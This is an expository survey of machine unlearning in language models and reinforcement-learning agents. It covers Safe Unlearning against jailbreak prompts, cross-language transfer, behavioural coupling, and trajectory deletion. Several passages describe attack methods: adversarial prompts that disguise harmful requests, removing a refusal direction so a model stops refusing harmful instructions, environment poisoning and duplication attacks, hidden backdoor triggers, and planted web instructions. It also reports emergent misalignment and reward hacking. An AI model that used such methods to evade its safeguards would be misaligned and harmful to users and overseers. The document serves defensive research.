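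In every case, the original model has to show the behaviour in the new situation, or there is nothing to remove. A model that writes poor Swahili may fail to give burglary advice in Swahili for that reason alone. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, allow for this by measuring what remains as

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}.$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the average probability that the original model gives to the target answers, $p_U$ is the unlearned model's and $p_O$ is an oracle's. If these are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, then $R=0.25$, so a quarter of the target remains. A negative value means that unlearning lowered the probability below the oracle's. Skow and colleagues use the formula for facts, but it would work equally well for the rate of a behaviour. They also stop each method once it has removed about 95% of the target in the language used for unlearning.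 Otherwise, a method could appear to carry over well only because it had damaged the model more.

Unlearning can also carry over to requests that the model should still answer. A model that refused every request about locks would pass most tests for burglary advice, so each test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write harmless questions that need similar knowledge to the harmful ones. For example, it paired a request for help with insider trading with "What is VPN used for?" Tests should also cover related behaviours that the developer wants to keep, such as blunt criticism in a model that has unlearned insults.

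### Safe Unlearning

Zhang and colleagues wanted to protect models against adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. They reasoned that the disguises vary much more than the answers. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are similar whatever the disguise. They therefore expected unlearning the answers to be more effective than teaching the model to recognise every disguise.

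Their loss has three parts:

$$L=L_g+\theta L_r+\alpha L_h.$$

$L_h$ is the NPO loss on harmful answers, up to a constant factor. $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on refusals of the same questions, and $L_g$ is the same kind of loss on helpful answers to harmless questions. $\theta$ and $\alpha$ weight the other two losses relative to $L_g$, which has weight 1.

The training data contained 100 plainly worded harmful questions, with one refusal and five harmful answers for each. An open model without the usual refusals wrote 20 answers to each question, and a program kept the five with the least wording in common. The retain set was 500 harmless questions. The training data contained no adversarial prompts.

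Zhang and colleagues tested the 100 training questions, reworded versions of them, and 317 new questions from two other collections. They asked each question plainly and inside each of 20 adversarial prompts, for a total of 10,857 requests, and used a classifier to judge the answers. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The first three columns show how often adversarial prompts produced harmful answers, and the fourth shows the share of new questions for which at least one version produced one. The new questions in the table come from the smaller collection, which has 100.

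| Method | Training questions | Reworded | New questions | New, any version | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.1% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Refusal training | 57.0% | 56.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 87% | 37.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a limit | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 55% | 32.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.4% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 45% | 24.0% |

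Refusal training carried over to new topics but not to adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful question. On the larger collection of new questions, it lowered the rate of harmful answers to plain questions from 18.4% to 1.8%, but adversarial prompts still produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Safe Unlearning carried over to both, though it became slightly less effective with each step away from the training questions.

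DPO, which also trains directly against harmful answers, achieved most of the same protection. The results are therefore stronger evidence for training against harmful answers than for choosing unlearning over preference training. The ranking was the same on Mistral-7B, where adversarial prompts with new questions succeeded 38.5% of the time after refusal training, 14.5% after DPO and 6.9% after Safe Unlearning.

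Training with only 20 harmful questions reduced the success rate on new questions from 82.6% to 7.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta fine-tuned on about 100,000 safety examples, had a rate of 21.9% even with an extra safety instruction. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models and their training differ.

An attacker can try several prompts and keep the best result, which makes the fourth column of results more important than the average. If each of the 20 prompts had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about

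$$1-(1-0.044)^{20}\approx 59\%$$

of the questions. The actual figure was 45%, so the failures were somewhat concentrated on certain questions. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the answers counted as unsafe only agreed to help and gave no specific instructions.

The last column shows that Safe Unlearning also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Vicuna refused three times as many as before, although refusal training and DPO were worse. On Mistral, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose less with DPO (from 3.6% to 13.2%) than with Safe Unlearning (to 19.6%).

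### Why unlearning a few harmful answers affects others

Zhang and colleagues attribute the carry-over to similarities between harmful answers. They plotted Vicuna's activations in two dimensions and found that plain harmful questions formed one cluster, while the same questions inside adversarial prompts formed others. A model that has learned to recognise the plain questions could therefore easily miss the adversarial versions. But harmful answers on different subjects lay close together and apart from harmless answers, so lowering the probability of a few could lower the probability of many.

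Some of the similarity is in the wording. After one new harmful question, the probability of a word in the opening "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.42 to about $10^{-11}$. After a harmless question about Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" in a similar opening fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. So the model had learned to avoid the phrase mainly in harmful contexts.

The plots are suggestive, but their harmless answers were replies to harmless questions, so the two groups differed in subject as well as in harmfulness. The change in openings might also reflect suppression, where the model can't begin a harmful answer but still has the knowledge to finish one. These tests used only prompts, so they can't rule this out.

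If unlearning carries over because harmful answers share content, it should carry over less when the answers have less in common. A later version of the paper notes that two sets of instructions for the same weapon overlap heavily, while two persuasive articles that play down a genocide can use quite different arguments. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for such open-ended writing as harder to unlearn, which fits their explanation and suggests a limit on carry-over to new formats.

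Later work supports the result more than the explanation. The later version of *Safe Unlearning* reports similar benefits in models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also claims that unlearning harmful outputs protects better against unfamiliar attacks than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. *JPU* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, retested Safe Unlearning and reports attack success rates from under 1% to almost 16%. The highest rate is well above those in the original study, so the protection depends on the attack.

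### From one language to another

If this explanation is right, unlearning in English should also carry over to Hindi to the extent that the model represents harmful answers the same way in both languages.

Unlearning facts in one language often carries over poorly to others. Skow and colleagues taught models invented facts in one language, unlearned them in that language, and tested 173 other combinations of language and script. RMU removed the facts completely in the original language but only 63.5% on average in the others, and 75.4% remained in the worst one. Gradient difference averaged 110.5%, overshooting the oracle.

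Changing the script of a question could restore access to an unlearned fact. After a model unlearned an author's genre using Hindi questions in Roman letters, the probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer depends on shared script, language family and how much of each language was in the pretraining data.

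*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning facts with unlearning a behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model across ten languages. Unlearning invented facts mostly affected the language of the training examples. In one case, a model that had unlearned a fictional author's prize in English invented a different prize when asked in English, but named the right one in French. Transfer was also uneven. Unlearning in Russian lowered the probability of the answers in English to 20% of its earlier level, while unlearning in English lowered it in Russian only to 38%. Grammatical similarity was the best predictor of transfer in the study, but the correlation was at most 0.40, which accounts for about 16% of the variation.

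Farashah and colleagues trained a model against choosing stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions about people from particular countries. Each question included the option "Unknown", which the training encouraged while lowering the probability of stereotyped answers. When the training was in English, the model chose substantially fewer stereotyped answers in all the tested languages.

Behaviours may therefore carry over between languages better than facts, but the difference could have other explanations. The researchers had taught the model the invented facts in all ten languages, which may have created several partly separate copies, whereas the stereotypes came from pretraining. The training on stereotypes also supplied a replacement answer, "Unknown", and a model that picked it whenever a question mentioned a nationality would have scored just as well. Questions with known answers,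 such as which language most Brazilians speak, would reveal whether the model was doing this.

Research on toxic language also points to partial transfer. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which DPO with English data alone reduced toxicity in other languages, and another in which unlearning harmful answers worked across several languages when it was done in both English and the answers' original language. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), fine-tuning in one language often reduced toxicity in others, but two models trained on English examples improved little in Chinese and Hindi.

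Ordinary safety fine-tuning has a similar gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, who found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in well-represented ones, even when the user had no bad intent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in these languages were only weakly connected to the activations that represent safety in English, which may explain the difference.

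That evidence is correlational and concerns prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' explanation depends on the similarity of answers. Applying the same analysis to harmful answers in different languages would test the explanation better. If those answers lie close together even when the prompts do not, unlearning answers in English could carry over further than training on refusals in English.

### From conversation to action

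A brief search found no study in which a model unlearns a behaviour in conversation and is then tested on tasks that involve using tools. The closest evidence is Tang and Khanna's investment simulation.

The explanation for Safe Unlearning gives some reason to doubt that the method would carry over to tool use. Its training lowers the probability of harmful prose, including stock openings. An agent that commits fraud may write only short commands, each of which could also appear in an honest task. For example, an agent buying a gift card with a stolen account would open the same page and press the same buttons as for a legitimate purchase.

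A fair test would therefore use matched tasks, such as buying the card with the user's own account and buying it with somebody else's. The score should depend on whether the purchase went through, because an agent can write a refusal after placing the order. The tester also has to confirm that the model can complete the honest purchase, since otherwise a failed fraud might only reflect poor browsing skills.

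### Behaviours that are linked

Training can spread to behaviours the developer did not intend to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on prompts unrelated to code. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues use the term "behavioural coupling" for cases where training one behaviour brings out another. They also cite a study in which training a model to reply more warmly made it more sycophantic. Through such couplings, later training on something harmless could bring back an unlearned behaviour.

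Hahm and colleagues studied links between behaviours by creating some themselves. One set of 1,000 documents described Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. Training a model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, produced neither behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, and it began to discourage friendships as well.

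They repeated this with two other characters and a second model. The behaviour that the fine-tuning had not targeted appeared in 23–93% of answers, but never in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents.

The links were fairly specific. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning on an interest in chemistry produced the wish for conquest in only 10% of answers, and fine-tuning on an interest in AI never produced it.

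Links could also form chains. When some documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style also produced whisky recommendations. Reading the documents one at a time would not reveal this connection. Some links worked in only one direction. For example, training the model to discourage friendships did not make it adopt the rubber-duck style.

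Hahm and colleagues then tested whether unlearning an unwanted behaviour could stop it from emerging when the model was fine-tuned on a linked one. Before fine-tuning, they applied NPO for only 50 training steps, using 1,000 examples of the unwanted behaviour. For all three characters, the model still learned the linked behaviour, which appeared in 98–100% of answers, while the unwanted one stayed at 0%. Without unlearning, the same fine-tuning had brought out the unwanted behaviour in 49–93% of answers.

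Hahm and colleagues point out that the method works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to unlearn. The forget set and the test also asked similar questions, so the test did not require the unlearning to generalise far. The researchers did not try to retrain the unlearned behaviour directly, which leaves open whether NPO had only suppressed it. They also did not check what happens to a chain of behaviours when a developer unlearns the middle one. If the duck style still led to whisky recommendations, unlearning would have blocked one behaviour without breaking the connection between the others.

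### When unlearning adds a behaviour

Unlearning can itself bring out behaviours that have no obvious connection with the forget set. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, demonstrated this with a variant of RMU. In place of a random vector, the target for the activations on hazardous text is

$$h(x)+c\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $h(x)$ is the original model's list of activations for a text $x$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction linked to a concept such as refusal, and $c$ sets how far to move along it. A probe supplies the direction.

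The forget set contained biology and cybersecurity texts, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. When Dang and colleagues used the refusal direction as the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing 100%, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. When they instead removed the refusal direction from the activations, the model went from refusing 98.1% of harmful instructions to refusing 1.9%.

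A likely reason is that the Wikipedia texts contained no user instructions. The retain loss protected the model's activations on encyclopedia articles but did little to protect its responses to requests. If so, adding ordinary requests and replies to the retain set should reduce the side effect.

The same technique made Mistral-7B more likely to use an ability it already had. Given only a country's name, with no instruction, the model gave the capital 11.9% of the time before unlearning and 70.4% afterwards. The original model had scored 91.5% when the prompt asked for the capital, so unlearning had not taught it new geography.

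Random targets are less likely to have such specific effects, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove that for two directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, one of them random, the chance that their product exceeds $\epsilon$ in size is at most

$$2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 1.2%. In the Llama experiment, a random target raised refusals of harmless instructions by only one percentage point. But random targets can still do damage. One Mistral model trained this way answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive examples in a sentiment test, which it had never done before unlearning.

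### What predicts carry-over

If shared representations explain carry-over, a developer should be able to estimate it before unlearning. Skow and colleagues tried this for languages with COVER, a program that chooses a few languages to unlearn in when using all of them would cost too much or damage the model. COVER compares the model's activations for the same material in different languages and uses the results of earlier unlearning runs to predict which combinations will work. Compared with an uninformed choice, this reduced the remaining access to what had been unlearned by 7.8–27.3% in the other languages.

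That improvement is moderate, and it concerns facts rather than behaviours. The equivalent test for a behaviour would compare the activations for harmful answers in the forget set with those for answers on a new topic, in a new format or in another language, and check whether greater similarity predicts greater carry-over. For Safe Unlearning, the researchers used the clusters to explain results they already had, so the clusters are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

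Similarity to the forget set also can't predict every side effect. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the instructions that Llama refused had little in common with the hazardous texts. The gap in the retain set was probably a better predictor there, as it was when Tang and Khanna's models stopped following harmless system prompts.

There is least evidence for tools, followed by output formats, where the evidence is mostly examples. Most of the models in these studies had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may represent different languages and tasks more similarly. This could help a removal carry over to new languages and tasks, but it could also damage more of the behaviours that a developer wants to keep.

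## Forgetting in reinforcement learning agents

Most of these studies measure what a model writes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, so it may later have to forget a way of acting.

A robot might deliver post in an office building where one floor is a grid of nine squares, with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. The robot starts at A1, the post tray is at C1, and a cabinet blocks B1 between them. The robot is the agent, and the floor with its rules is the environment. At each step the agent receives a state, which here lists the robot's square, the tray's square and any blocked squares next to the robot. It then picks an action: up, down, left or right. The rewards are −1 point for every move and 10 points for reaching the tray.

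The quickest delivery goes through A2, B2 and C2. It takes four moves and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. A longer one goes through row 3, takes six moves and earns 4 points. A trajectory is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one run.

The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many agents derive it from a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. At A2, moving right leads to the tray in three moves, so its value is 7. Moving up leads there in five, so its value is 5, and the trained robot goes right. (Real systems usually count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.)

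The robot's owner might want it to forget an environment, a trajectory or a way of acting. If the tenant of this floor moves out and asks the owner to delete the layout, the target is an environment. If somebody has tampered with the record of one delivery, the target is that trajectory. If B2 turns out to be a private office, the target is the robot's habit of cutting through it, and the robot should still deliver the post. This last target is the closest of the three to a behaviour in a language model.

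### Making an agent fail in one environment

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it. They propose two methods.

In decremental reinforcement learning, the agent first wanders through the target environment at random to collect experience. A trained agent would reach its goal too quickly to see much of the place. Training then lowers

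$$L_u=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)\rVert_\infty\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\not\sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_\pi(s)\rVert_\infty\big].$$

$S_u$ is the set of states in the target environment, $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ is the new one. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the actions. The left-hand term shrinks the Q-values in the target environment, and the right-hand term holds them steady elsewhere.

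Ye and colleagues describe the left-hand term as minimising the agent's reward, but on the standard reading it pulls the values towards zero. At A2, the values of moving right (7) and moving up (5) would both fall until neither move looked better. With no preference, the robot would wander, which fits the random behaviour the researchers say they want.

Environment poisoning leaves the agent's learning rule alone and changes the environment. After an action, the agent observes a false result. For example, moving right from A2 might seem to put the robot back in A1, as if something blocked B2. The agent keeps learning in this false version, while another learning program chooses the changes. In round $i$, that program's reward is

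$$R_i=\lambda_1\,\Delta\big(\pi_i(s_i)\,\|\,\pi'(s_i)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{s\notin S_u}\sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

$\Delta$ measures how much the agent's policy has changed in the target environment, and the double sum is the agent's expected reward in the other environments. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between the two. The program therefore learns to mislead the agent on one floor without harming its performance on the others.

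In grid worlds, decremental learning raised the agent's average number of steps in the target environment from 19.3 to 55.8 and lowered its average reward from −44 to −273.5. Poisoning had a similar effect in the target environment and disturbed performance in some of the other environments less. Each method took about 20 seconds to forget one environment out of twenty, compared with about 200 seconds for retraining. Results were similar in a simulated home and a three-dimensional maze.

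Ye and colleagues also treated each user of a film recommendation system as an environment. After the system forgot one user, its accuracy for that person fell from 92% to 69% with decremental learning and to 64% with poisoning. Its accuracy for other users hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as random recommendation, but random choices would be right half the time, because the network only decides whether to recommend a film. The system may therefore still predict something about the user's taste, perhaps because other people share it.

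### What an observer can work out

Ye and colleagues check whether an agent has forgotten an environment by testing whether an observer can reconstruct it from the agent's actions. A program generates random guesses about where each action leads. It keeps the guesses under which the agent's behaviour makes the most sense, combines pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats these steps. In a grid of 25 squares, this method recovered 50% of the environment before unlearning and 20% afterwards.

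This test provides the best argument for defining forgetting as failure. An efficient robot reveals the layout of a floor, because its detour through row 2 suggests that something blocks B1. To hide the layout from an observer, the robot has to move badly. It also has to move irregularly, because a robot that always headed away from the tray would reveal the tray's location. Ye and colleagues recognise this risk and argue that the randomness in both methods reduces it.

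But the result would be easier to interpret with a third figure, for an agent that had never trained in that environment. If that agent also found its way around the obstacles, an observer could reconstruct much of the layout from its movements too. The 50% would then partly measure how well the agent navigates, not only what it remembers.

### Failing somewhere and never having trained there

Ye and colleagues trained an agent from scratch without the target environment, and it performed almost as well in that environment as the original agent. It had learned from the other environments to avoid obstacles and head for the goal.

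The post robot would do the same. Suppose it has trained on every floor but this one. At A1 it detects a blocked square between itself and the tray, so it goes up. At A2 the way is clear, so it turns right and delivers the post in four moves. A robot that takes twenty moves after unlearning does worse than this oracle, so it has forgotten too much.

The researchers conclude that retraining is the wrong standard for reinforcement unlearning. They built another baseline that does meet their definition, but they had to keep the experience from the target environment and use it to train the new agent to fail there. A tenant who had asked the owner to delete that data might well object to its being kept and used for training.

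An agent's failures also provide evidence of what it was made to forget, as with the household robot that performs a forgotten task at random. When Ye and colleagues tested their unlearned agents in five unfamiliar environments, performance held up. A post robot made to forget one floor in this way would therefore do badly only on that floor, which could reveal which tenant had asked for the deletion.

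Ye and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that people, too, are slow to find things in a place they have forgotten. This is true of some places, but a person who has forgotten one supermarket can still find the milk fairly quickly because supermarkets have similar layouts.

Training in an environment can give an agent knowledge that it could not get elsewhere. For example, a larger floor might have a dead end that the robot can't detect from a distance. A robot that had trained there might need 8 moves, and one that had not might need 12. Data deletion should then bring the trained robot to 12 moves, and a result of 50 would be as wrong as 8.

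The choice of definition matters most where failure is dangerous. In a simulated aircraft landing, collisions in the forgotten environment tripled after unlearning with either method, which Ye and colleagues treat as a warning about safety. Making an agent fail is therefore reasonable only if it will never have to work in that environment again, or if hiding the layout justifies the accidents.

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers only data deletion and does not treat bad performance as a sign of forgetting. Its algorithm learns from one user per episode and adds noise as it learns. The noise makes the algorithm "$\rho$-TV-stable", meaning that leaving out one user changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0.05$, an outcome with a probability of 30% would have a probability between 25% and 35% without that user. The paper shows that the agent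 can learn nearly as efficiently as is possible at a given level of stability. But the method builds on an algorithm that keeps a table of states, so it is better suited to the post robot than to a large neural network.

### Forgetting recorded trajectories

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. This suits places such as hospitals, which can't let an untrained program try out treatments on patients. Nobody has access to the environment during training, so the developer can't poison it to make the agent forget. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an unlearning method for offline agents.

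One could try changing the rewards in the unwanted records and training the agent further. Gong and colleagues tested this with random rewards, drawn evenly from the range between the lowest and highest in the data. This method can reinforce the behaviour it is meant to remove. The post robot's lowest reward is −1, for an ordinary move, and its highest is 9, for the move that reaches the tray. A random reward would average 4, so the quick delivery would earn about 16 points instead of 6.

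The developer could instead give every move in the unwanted record the worst reward, −1. But the last move, from C2 to C1, is also part of the longer delivery that the robot should keep, so the robot might learn that reaching the tray is pointless. Gong and colleagues reject worst-case rewards because of this kind of damage to performance, but they don't test this claim.

Their own method, TrajDeleter, has two phases. The forgetting phase maximises

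$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_m}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big],$$

where $D_f$ contains the trajectories to forget, $D_m$ contains the rest, and $\pi'(s)$ is the action that the new policy takes in state $s$. This steers the agent towards poor actions in states from the unwanted records and good actions in states from the others. The two aims conflict wherever the records share states, as the two deliveries share A1, A2 and C2, and training can become unstable. A phase of convergence training follows, which uses only the retained data and minimises

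$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_m}\big[\lVert Q^{\pi'}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\rVert_2\big].$$

This brings the values for the retained data back towards those of the original agent.

Gong and colleagues tested TrajDeleter on three simulated robots that learn to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They used six offline learning algorithms and removed 1% or 5% of the trajectories. TrajDeleter's two phases took 10,000 training steps in total, compared with a million for retraining. For the hopper, unlearning took 3.4 minutes instead of 200.

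The researchers also needed a way to tell whether an agent had forgotten a trajectory. Their auditor fine-tunes the original agent on all the data several times, producing a set of agents that have certainly learned from the trajectory. It records the values each one assigns along the trajectory and along versions with slightly altered states. If the unlearned agent's values are an outlier in this group, the auditor counts the trajectory as forgotten. In a test on trajectories whose origin was known, about 99% of those the auditor attributed to the training data did come from it, but the auditor missed about a fifth of the training trajectories.

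The table shows the share of supposedly forgotten trajectories that the auditor still attributed to the training data, averaged over the algorithms and the two amounts of data.

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the trajectories | 2.7% | 0.55% | 1.9% |
| Further training on retained data | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.1% |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
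| TrajDeleter | 7.35% | 0.45% | 9.45% |

The unlearned robots also moved about as well as retrained ones, with average returns (total rewards) that differed by 2.2% or less. Without convergence training, the hopper's return was about 1,300 points lower, a large drop given that a retrained hopper scores about 3,400. The half-cheetah did slightly better without this training.

These results are less conclusive than they look, partly because Gong and colleagues use two definitions of forgetting. Their formal definition requires the agent to behave as if it had trained without the unwanted trajectories. Their method, following Ye and colleagues, is meant to make the agent perform worse in the states those trajectories contain. The unwanted and remaining trajectories came from the same policy, so the remaining 95% or 99% probably teach an agent to act well in most of those states anyway.

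The auditor can't detect overshooting because it compares the unlearned agent only with agents trained on the trajectory. Values that are far too low therefore pass as easily as those of an agent that was never trained on it. In one hopper setting, the auditor still flagged 9.8% of the trajectories after retraining but none after TrajDeleter. Retraining is the standard in the formal definition, so the lower figure may mean that TrajDeleter overshot.

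TrajDeleter also failed with one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P. On the hopper and the walker, the auditor still flagged between 40% and 61% of the trajectories. Gong and colleagues suggest that the auditor is inaccurate for this algorithm because it misses many trajectories that the agent did learn from, but that error would make the share of flagged trajectories too low. After retraining with the same algorithm, the auditor flagged at most 4.3%, so it could detect forgetting.

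In the most convincing experiment, the researchers deliberately altered the actions in some of the trajectories. Agents trained on the resulting data lost 37% of their return on the hopper, 7% on the half-cheetah and 19% on the walker. After TrajDeleter removed the altered trajectories, average returns came within 2% of those of agents trained on clean data. Here good performance is the evidence of forgetting, and the test does not depend on the auditor.

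### Harm to similar environments

Suppose floor 7 of the building has the same layout as floor 3, including the cabinet. The robot receives the same states on both floors, so if training removes its preference for moving right at A2 on floor 3, it will start to wander on floor 7 as well. If the floors differ slightly, a neural network will still tend to produce similar behaviour on both, and some of the damage will carry over.

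*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker makes a near copy of somebody else's environment and publishes it where developers look for training material. Once an agent has trained on both, the attacker asks the agent's owner to delete the copy, and unlearning it can degrade the agent's performance in the original. Because an exact copy would be easy to spot, the attacker trains a generator that changes where some actions lead while keeping the agent's total reward about the same.

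A retain set offers limited protection. In their earlier methods, the researchers kept performance steady on only a sample of states from the other environments, because covering every state would take too much computing. That sample may include few states from the floor that most resembles the target. If the two floors are identical, no retain set can help, because the robot can't tell them apart and so can't do badly on one and well on the other. This conflict comes from defining forgetting as poor performance. Under data deletion, a robot that has lost the records of floor 3 but kept those of floor 7 should deliver the post efficiently on both.

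### Removing a habit

When an agent has a bad habit, its owner wants it to keep succeeding at its task, but in a different way. For example, somebody might have trained the post robot with a hidden trigger, so that it heads for the stairs whenever it sees a red sticker and behaves normally otherwise. Ye and colleagues cite BIRD, a 2023 method that detects such triggers in reinforcement learning agents and then resets the weights of the neurons most involved in the shortcut from trigger to action.

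Ye and colleagues also adapted their methods to unlearn a single trajectory within one environment, by lowering the values of the actions in it. If the value of moving right at A2 falls from 7 to below 5, the robot goes up instead and delivers the post by the longer route. In their grid world, the agent earned less along the target trajectory and kept its performance on the others. Unlearning a trajectory comes closer to changing a habit, because the robot loses one choice at A2 but still knows how to reach the tray.

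Language model agents raise the same problem with longer sequences of actions. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, give the example of a household agent that learned from a tampered record. The record shows how to put an alarm clock on a desk but includes an unnecessary step, running the microwave. The task still succeeds, so training rewards the whole sequence, and the agent may later run the microwave during other tasks. Shi and Wang target the whole trajectory for unlearning rather than the action itself, because many tasks need a microwave.

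Their method extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a way of training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt a task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}.$$

Here $r$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage $\hat A$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. *Quark* also used rewards to change what a model writes, but it scored single passages, whereas here the reward depends on a series of actions that affect one another.

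Shi and Wang add the unwanted trajectory to the group as though the model had just produced it, with a reward slightly below that of the worst real attempt. Suppose the post robot makes four deliveries by row 3, each worth 4 points. The unwanted trajectory, through the private office, really earns 6 points, but the method assigns it 3.9. If GRPO then scored all five together, the unwanted trajectory would get an advantage of −2 and each of the others +0.5, even though the four deliveries were equally good and the robot had no reason to change how it made them.

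To avoid this, the method calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the real attempts alone, so that each of them scores zero. The unwanted trajectory's score would now be enormously negative, because $\sigma$ is zero, so the method sets a lower limit:

$$\hat A^f=\max\!\left(\frac{r^f-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\,-\lambda\right),$$

where $r^f$ is the reward assigned to the unwanted trajectory. With $\lambda=0.1$, its score is −0.1. Each update pushes the robot gently away from the office route and leaves its other deliveries alone.

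Shi and Wang tested the method on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They report that it removed the target trajectories, kept success rates steady and did better on both counts than methods designed for unlearning knowledge. They measure forgetting in two ways. Exact match checks whether the agent repeats the same sequence of actions. A robot that bumped into a wall once and then crossed the office as before would count as having forgotten by this measure, so a language model also judges how similar the new trajectory is to the old one.

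Neither measure involves further training, so they cannot be used to distinguish suppression from removal. The forget set also consists of specific trajectories for specific tasks. To test whether a habit is gone, a tester would have to start the robot from other squares or on other floors and check whether it still cuts through private offices.

The method might also help remove reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen a habit of exploiting flaws in the scoring, whereas this method ignores the unwanted trajectory's actual score. This makes it worth trying, but the household and shopping experiments don't show that it would work on reward hacking.

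The older methods do not transfer directly to models trained with GRPO. Decremental learning and TrajDeleter both work by changing a Q-function, which GRPO lacks because it compares attempts with one another. Shi and Wang present removing trajectories from language model agents as a new problem, and they borrow the aim of the earlier studies more than the techniques.

An agent can also pick up something unwanted while it is working, for example from a web page that contains hidden instructions. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) deals with this case, which concerns the state of a running session and not the trained weights. It defines exact forgetting by

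$$U(R_T,z)=R_T^{-z},$$

where $R_T$ is the state of the session after $T$ steps, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $R_T^{-z}$ is the state that the session would have reached if the agent had never seen the item $z$. Under this definition, an agent that became worse at its task would have forgotten correctly only if its twin without $z$ were equally bad at it.
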